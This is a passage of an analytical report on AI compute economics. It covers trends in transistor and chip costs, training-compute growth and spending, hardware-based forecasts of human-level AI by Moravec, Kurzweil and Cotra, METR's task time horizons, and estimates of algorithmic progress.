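| 10 | 148-fold | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.8 | 6.1 |

When the forecast allows shocks to carry over from one year to the next, the central estimate for ten years ahead is a 148-fold fall in transistor cost, with a 95% range from 15-fold to 1,500-fold. The range is this wide even though transistors are one of the steadier technologies. Fast-improving technologies are usually more erratic, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies noise of 0.40 for one that improves as fast as transistors did. Memory chips are evidence against crediting the roadmap for transistors' steadiness, because they came from the same industry and their noise of 0.38 was about what their own rate of improvement implies.

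The estimated prices of Apple's phone chips allow a test on later data. A billion transistors cost Apple about $7 in 2013 and $1.25 in 2024, a 5.6-fold fall, or about 7.5-fold after inflation. With the same drift and noise, the central forecast for those 11 years is a 245-fold fall, with a 95% range of 21-fold to 2,800-fold. The actual fall was nearly three standard deviations short of the forecast, which should happen well under 1% of the time. The two series don't match exactly, because the older one covers many kinds of transistors and the newer one covers one customer's processors. But using the higher 2024 wafer price widens the gap, and the inflation-adjusted fall would have had to be almost three times as large to reach the bottom of the range.

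The most likely explanation is that the drift itself changed. The formula allows for random shocks and for error in estimating the drift, but it assumes that the true drift stays constant. A forecaster could have noticed the change by watching its causes, since wafer prices began to rise much faster after 2014 and density gains shrank from about 2018.

Using only recent data would have revealed the slowdown sooner, but it would also have increased the forecast error. If yearly shocks are independent, the error of a ten-year forecast grows from a factor of 2.4 with 37 yearly changes to a factor of 3.7 with five. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail, so for most technologies the old data were worth keeping.

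## Training compute: how much of its growth comes from cheaper hardware

Training compute has grown much faster than computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language models have used five times as much training compute each year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. That adds up to roughly a 10,000-fold increase in six years. Computing per dollar, growing at 32% to 49% a year, would have improved only 5- to 11-fold in that time, so developers got most of the extra computing by spending more.

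### Splitting the fivefold growth

Training compute equals spending on hardware time multiplied by computing per dollar, so dividing training compute's growth factor of 5 by the growth factor of computing per dollar gives the growth in spending. The table does this for three estimates of computing per dollar and shows how long training compute would take to grow a hundredfold if developers kept spending the same amount on each training run.

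| Growth in computing per dollar | Growth in spending | Cheaper hardware's share of the growth | Years to a hundredfold increase on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% a year (Epoch AI's long-run trend) | 3.8-fold a year | 17% | 17 |
| 37% a year (NVIDIA's best chips since 2007) | 3.6-fold a year | 20% | 15 |
| 49% a year (AI chips sold in 2023–2025) | 3.4-fold a year | 25% | 12 |

Cheaper hardware supplies about a fifth of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years with spending still rising, but would take about 15 years on a fixed budget. The 15-year estimate assumes that prices keep falling for the developer. Rents for AI chips rose in 2026, so a company renting on a fixed budget could have trained only a smaller model than the year before.

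Epoch AI also estimates directly that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. That leaves 43% a year for growth in computing per dollar, or 22% of the growth in training compute. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent, because cost estimates usually start from chip prices.

An older estimate gives cheaper hardware a larger share. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI put the growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year at the time, which would leave about two fifths of the growth to cheaper hardware. One likely reason for the larger share is that the period from 2016 includes the one-off gain from NVIDIA's Tensor Cores. The smaller share is probably better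 for forecasting.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Developers spent the money on faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each, using the models with the most training compute since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Cheaper hardware accounts for less than that 27%, because newer chips also cost more.

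Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* argues that training runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. A developer that ties up its chips for so long misses the better chips and training methods that appear in the meantime. If run lengths stopped growing and everything else continued, training compute would grow 3.3- to 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a hundredfold increase would take nearly four years. To maintain fivefold growth, developers would have to add chips faster or spread each run over several sites.

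### The largest AI supercomputers

The machines used for training show a similar pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collects data on about 500 systems built between 2019 and early 2025, and fits trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis.

| Property | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend extended to June 2030 |
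|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers (FLOP/s) | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Number of AI chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $200 billion |

Speed per dollar grew about 1.32-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's long-run trend for chips. Cheaper hardware therefore accounted for about 30% of the growth in speed, and higher spending accounted for the other 70%. Cheaper hardware's share is larger here than for training runs because longer runs increase spending on hardware time but not the cost of the machine.

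The speed of company-owned machines grew faster, about threefold a year, when Pilz and colleagues measured each chip at the numerical precision that suits it best. Training runs also lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and together these give 4.2-fold annual growth, close to the growth in training compute. The largest runs needed only about a tenth of the speed of the largest company-owned machines, so developers could get a one-time tenfold increase by giving a whole machine to one run. That is worth about 17 months of growth at the current rate.

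The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost. So far, the extrapolation has been too low. It put the leading system at the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in June 2026. By November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million, about twice the trend for that month. The two figures use somewhat different measures of speed, so the gap may be smaller.

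### What the big technology firms spend

Most AI developers rent computing from a few technology companies or belong to one. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Year | Capital spending of the four firms | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | |
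| 2025 | about $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026, companies' plans in October | $720–740 billion | about 78% |
| 2027, Bank of America's upper estimate | $1,163 billion | about 59% |

The 2025 figure comes from a Financial Times count. The 2027 estimate, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), may cover more companies. The totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary servers.

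The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on them has grown about 70% a year, much more slowly than spending on the largest training runs. Dividing 2.5 by 1.7 leaves growth of 47% a year from cheaper hardware, or about 42% of the total growth. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for about twice as large a share of growth in the world's total supply as in the largest runs, which have been using a growing fraction of that supply.

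Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long frontier labs' computing can keep growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the computing in operation at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, as these rates imply, it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five.

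After that, their growth can't exceed the growth of the total. Keeping it at fourfold would require worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 5% of world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

### Revenue, electricity and chip supply

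AI companies' revenue has so far grown almost as fast as training costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose ninefold in 2025 and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. But tripling every year for four more years would take OpenAI's revenue from $40 billion to about $3.2 trillion, so revenue growth will probably slow before 2030.

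The technology firms that build the data centres have less room to increase spending. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*, a Turkish news report, compares the four firms' capital spending with the cash their businesses generated. They spent $257 billion out of $402 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and $497 billion out of $498 billion a year later. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and finds that the five firms spent $32 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one big AI data-centre operator to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

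Borrowing can cover the gap for a while. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it arranged when the company's annual revenue was around $9 billion. On this evidence, Epoch AI judges in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders were somewhat cautious, however. They accepted 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt, which Broadcom had partly guaranteed, but demanded 8.5% on a smaller, riskier portion without the guarantee. Broadcom helps make the chips, so part of the demand for them depends on a supplier's credit.

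Electricity limits how large a single site can be. Epoch AI finds that the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because energy efficiency and computing per dollar have improved at similar rates. Spending more on chips therefore takes proportionally more power. Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint, since the projected 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Developers can partly avoid this limit by training across several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have.

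Chips, especially their high-bandwidth memory, were the tighter limit in 2025 and 2026. Pilz and colleagues calculated that a two-million-chip machine would need between 1% and 27% of the AI chips made in 2030, so chip supply need not stop the largest single project. But it does limit how fast all projects can grow together, and new fabs take years to build. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests it could not spend as fast as it wanted.

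Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new AI computing has slowed further since 2024. The change is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

### Dating human-level AI from hardware prices

Long before companies spent billions on training, some forecasters used the falling price of computing to predict when machines would match human intelligence. Their argument has four premises:

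1. Matching the human brain takes a certain amount of computing.
2. Computing per dollar will keep improving at a known rate.
3. Someone will spend a certain sum on the hardware.
4. Once the hardware is affordable, human-level AI will follow.

A forecaster can use the first three premises to work out how many more doublings of affordable computing are needed, then multiply by the doubling time to get a date. If the estimate for the brain is a hundred times too low, the date is 6.6 doublings later. That delay is 17 years with a fixed budget and a doubling every 2.5 years, but less than three years at the recent pace of training compute, which doubles every 5.2 months. The date is therefore much less sensitive to the estimate for the brain as long as spending keeps growing rapidly.

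Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated the brain's computing power mainly from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied to get 10^14 instructions a second. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had used a tenth of that, and expected it to be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These prices and dates imply that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months.

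The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed 10^16 calculations a second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected a personal computer to reach this speed by about 2020. He also argued that the rate of improvement was rising, and he expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

The last column of the table shows what the same speed cost in 2025 on 16-bit numbers. The figures are for the Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, at about $42,000, a price implied by Epoch AI's comparison with the P100.

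| Forecast | Speed needed per second | Expected price and date | Cost of that speed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 by 2030 | about $170 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | cheap machines in the 2020s | about $1,700 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | about $1,000 around 2020 | about $170,000 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts held up well, though the first was too cautious. Five years after Kurzweil's target date, hardware still cost 170 times the price he forecast, or about 30 times if 4-bit numbers are enough. If performance per dollar grew 37% a year, closing that gap would take another 11 to 16 years. The comparison favors all three forecasts because AI chips reach their rated speed only on highly parallel work.

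Kurzweil and Moravec also underestimated how much anyone would spend. Colossus cost $7 billion and is about 20,000 times as fast as Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. So his 2029 date for human-level AI could still prove right even though his hardware price was far off, and Moravec's accurate prices don't show that the fourth premise is correct.

### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, changed the first premise in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computing it would take to train, rather than run, a model that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates ranged from about 10^24 FLOP, the computing a brain does while a person grows up, to about 10^41 FLOP, the computing all nervous systems did during evolution. She gave most weight to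 estimates in between, which came from scaling up neural networks to the size of a brain.

Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years before eventually levelling off. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of US output. She also assumed that training methods would improve. From these assumptions, she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

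Her price forecast has been accurate. It implied a fourfold improvement in computing per dollar from 2020 to 2025, and by Epoch AI's prices, NVIDIA's GB300 offers roughly four times as much as its 2020 A100.

Spending is harder to check because companies rarely publish the cost of a training run. If Colossus lasts five years, using all of it for four months costs about $0.5 billion in hardware, half of Cotra's figure for 2025. The table extends both figures forward from 2025, using the older and newer estimates of how fast training costs grow.

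| Year | Cotra's path | $0.5 billion growing 2.4-fold a year | $0.5 billion growing 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2028 | $2.8 billion | $7 billion | $21 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $40 billion | $260 billion |

Cotra's estimate of spending up to 2026 was close, but growth since then looks much faster than she assumed. On her path, larger hardware budgets and falling prices together raise training compute 23-fold between 2025 and 2030. Fivefold growth a year would raise it about 3,100-fold. The highest figure in the table is close to her ceiling of 1% of US output, which her own path doesn't reach until the early 2040s. That figure is also the least likely, given the limits on power, chips and money.

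Machines passed her lowest estimate without any sudden change. At 40% of its peak speed, Colossus would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In his view, the brain and an AI system solve problems in such different ways that the resources one uses are almost no guide to what the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers draw 20 watts. The computing required also depends on what researchers know, so a new idea can cut it by an unknown factor at an unknown time. He suspected that forecasters were fitting their assumptions to a date about thirty years away, which he thought would sound reasonable whenever the forecast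 was made.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's framework was more useful for setting bounds on the date than for predicting it exactly. New ideas would mostly reduce the computing needed and bring the date forward, so an estimate based on current methods could serve as a rough upper limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, had already defended comparisons with biology in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), noting that powered flight came soon after engines matched birds in power for their weight, even though aeroplanes work differently from birds.

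Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a precise date. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. Much of the change came from her decision that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, which is a less demanding target. Her forecast moved ten years in two years, mostly for reasons other than hardware, so it does not depend much on the price of chips. But the bounding argument has held up, since developers have made large gains by using more computing with broadly similar methods.

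*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, draws on both Moravec and Cotra and weakens the fourth premise. It assumes that the share of work tasks AI can do rises gradually with the computing available to train and run it, adjusted for better methods, with no single threshold for human-level AI. This fits gradual progress better, but the user still has to specify how the share of tasks depends on computing, which can't be derived from hardware prices.

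## AI capability trends compared with Moore's law

Forecasters can't predict AI's abilities from hardware prices alone, so many measure those abilities directly and extend the trend. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that estimates the length of the software tasks AI models can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law. Researchers have also compared Moore's law with the falling price of AI performance and with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

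### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and AI models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every attempt.

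METR hired engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length, and its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, METR fitted this curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

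Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability of success is 50% when t equals h, and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer.

The models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is ln 4/ln 5, or 0.86, and a model completes 20% of tasks that are five times as long as its 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. On this curve, it would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

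METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the line without making it steeper. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and estimated that it would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

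### New tasks and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It retested 14 models on the new set. The table gives the doubling times in days.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
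| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The first row is a weak test of the new tasks because METR carried over the old results for the earliest models. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

The starting year of the trend affects projections even more. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the trend from there to the end of 2026 gives 22 hours at the growth rate since 2019, 44 hours at the rate since 2023 and 120 hours at the rate since 2024.

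METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. An error in those estimates would affect the results for recent models much more than those for older ones, so it could change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

Corrections and modelling choices also change the estimates. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time. In a note later that month, METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%, and that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

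### The 16-hour ceiling

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if some of METR's tasks are too hard for the model. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest. After a correction in March, METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or nearly a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

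In May, METR added an estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Even someone who knows the trend well can miss a change of pace. Cotra (2026) describes an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. Five weeks later METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which was above the 12 hours it was later corrected to. By early March Cotra, who now works at METR, considered her forecast much too conservative.

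METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, although the best models had improved over the year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

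Newsroom America says the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, but the figure in the 2025 paper was seven months. The 18-month version of Moore's law came from a similar confusion.

### How the record compares with Moore's

The time horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The table compares this growth with Moore's law at three dates, using Moore's own counts for the first two and counting from the Intel 4004 to NVIDIA's Rubin package for the third.

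| Trend | Years of data | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law in 1965 | 6 | 6 |
| Moore's law in 1975 | 16 | 15 |
| Moore's law in 2026 | 54 | 27 |
| METR's time horizon in early 2026 | 7 | 14 |

METR's record of AI time horizons covers about as many doublings as Moore's record did in 1975, when he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two. He could predict the slowdown because he had split past growth into its causes. Nobody has split the growth in time horizons as precisely.

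METR found that an exponential fitted its 2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It also decided against an S-curve, because the early part of one looks exponential and the data show no sign of where it would level off. An S-curve could still be right.

METR's time horizons are also a less stable measure than Moore's transistor counts. The Intel 4004's count is fixed at 2,300, but METR's estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when the tasks changed. The estimates also depend on the statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's public data and finds that an alternative to METR's curve predicted success on the tasks better overall.

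The measured length of a task also depends on whom METR times. In one experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. That gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 28 months at the original doubling rate.

The doubling time has held up better than the estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took people's failed attempts into account. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers. This possible bias, which remains untested, would make those tasks look shorter than they are and understate how fast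 horizons grew.

### Horizons on real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, unlike most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

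METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If each range is represented by its middle value on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. That rate is within the range of METR's doubling times, but the October horizon is less than a fifth of METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, an older model.

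Much of that gap could come from differences in the people used for comparison. METR's contractors don't know the projects they work on, whereas OpenAI's estimates are presumably for people who do.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. His main evidence is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The rough calculation above supports him, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though both are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate them. On this evidence, AI agents are succeeding more often at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. A company that needs reliable results would notice little progress, even while the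 50% horizon doubles every few months.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Another trend looks much more like a price index for chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the cost of a given score on an AI test falls. They combined the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025 with the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that each model read and wrote while taking the test. They then fitted this equation:

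log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score, transformed) + β₂ × time

The transformation is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main results cover only models for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better.

The three tests are GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Open-weight models are those anyone can download and run. Because many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it.

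| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models |

A 5.3-fold yearly fall means the price halves every five months, while the price of a calculation halves every 2.5 years on Epoch AI's long-run trend. The SWE-bench interval is so wide that the data are consistent with no fall. The record is also short, with only four to six halvings in 19 months.

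Gundlach and colleagues mention an earlier study by Ben Cottier and others, which found that prices fell between 10- and 1,000-fold a year. That study measured the price per token, but newer "reasoning" models write many more tokens before they answer, so the price of a token can fall much faster than the price of an answer. It also covered an earlier period, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

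Prices fell fastest for the best performance, dropping 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. A forecast that uses a single rate for "the price of AI" therefore needs to specify the level of performance it applies to.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers built larger models that used many more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the cost of the best score rises tenfold. On GPQA-Diamond, higher spending was associated with about half of the measured progress among the best-value models. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests.

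This pattern was milder for chips. Computing per dollar rose while the price of NVIDIA's best chip rose 23% a year.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computing. Gundlach and colleagues isolated it by removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the price declines for open-weight models. That left roughly a threefold improvement a year (3.2 times on GPQA-Diamond and 3.3 times on AIME).

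Their adjustment slightly overstates the role of hardware because it treats a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar as a 30% yearly fall in price, when it is a 23% fall. With that correction, algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 3.6-fold a year on AIME.

Other estimates are mostly lower. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computing needed to train an image-recognition model to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law would have cut the cost only 11-fold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT found that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months.

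| Estimate | What needed less computing | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image-recognition models, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, corrected | Running language models, 2024–2025 | about 3.5-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues say their result is similar to the 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 that Jon Saad-Falcon and others measured after accounting for better hardware. But that gain took two years, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

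The measured rate also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model rather than only those with the best value, the cost of reaching a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, a decline that cheaper hardware alone would explain.

Compounded over five years, progress of 1.7-fold a year reduces the computing needed 14-fold, and progress of 3.5-fold a year reduces it about 525-fold.

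### Why hardware doesn't set the pace

Better algorithms make the same hardware go further, so forecasters often combine them with training compute into one quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a fifth of that growth. The table also includes threefold algorithmic progress and shows how growth would change if one or more factors stopped improving.

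| What continues | Growth per year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
| Spending and algorithms | 11-fold | 1.9 years |
| Spending and hardware | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.1-fold | 3.3 years |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 4.2 years |

If computing per dollar stopped improving, a hundredfold increase would take only about ten weeks longer. If spending levelled off, hardware improvements would account for over a fifth of the growth instead of an eighth.

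In practice the factors depend on each other. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow if computing power stopped growing. The formula also leaves out data, as does *GATE*.

Growth in the time horizon sped up around 2024, even though growth in training compute did not. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability clearly began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

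A METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, supports the view that hardware doesn't determine the pace of AI progress. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered this figure highly uncertain.

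Outsiders can't check most of this. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and the index covers tasks that are easy to score. Anthropic's staff reported that its latest model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because much of the work has to wait for experiments to run.

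### Could AI speed up chips?

If AI can speed up AI research, it might also speed up the hardware trends. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought argued that AI could accelerate its own progress by improving software, improving chip technology and producing more chips. Better software can take effect soonest because it needs no new factories.

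Chip design is the part of hardware work that most resembles software. Engineers can check much of a design by simulation, so AI can get feedback without waiting for a factory to make the chip. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had included this small change in a forthcoming TPU.

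Larger gains are plausible, because specialised units and other design changes accounted for about a third of the increase in speed from NVIDIA's P100 to its Blackwell chip. If design also supplies a third of the growth in computing per dollar, and AI doubles the pace of design improvements, that growth would rise from 37% to 52% a year. Computing per dollar would then improve about 66-fold in a decade instead of 23-fold, but it would still grow much more slowly than training compute.

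Current models still struggle with the hardest specialist work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test covering chip design and ten other fields, including law, biology and finance. The best model scored 12% overall. The test is deliberately hard, so models that score low on it could still help with routine design work.

Manufacturing is harder to speed up. Making chips on a wafer takes several months, so an engineer who changes the process may wait that long to learn how the finished chips perform. AI could choose better experiments, but many of the results would still take months.

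AI may also be needed just to keep the old pace. Bloom and his colleagues estimated that the number of researchers working on chips had to grow by about 7% a year to keep density rising by 35% a year. If the number of researchers stayed constant, AI would have to make each one about 7% more productive every year, roughly doubling their productivity over ten years, before progress could accelerate.

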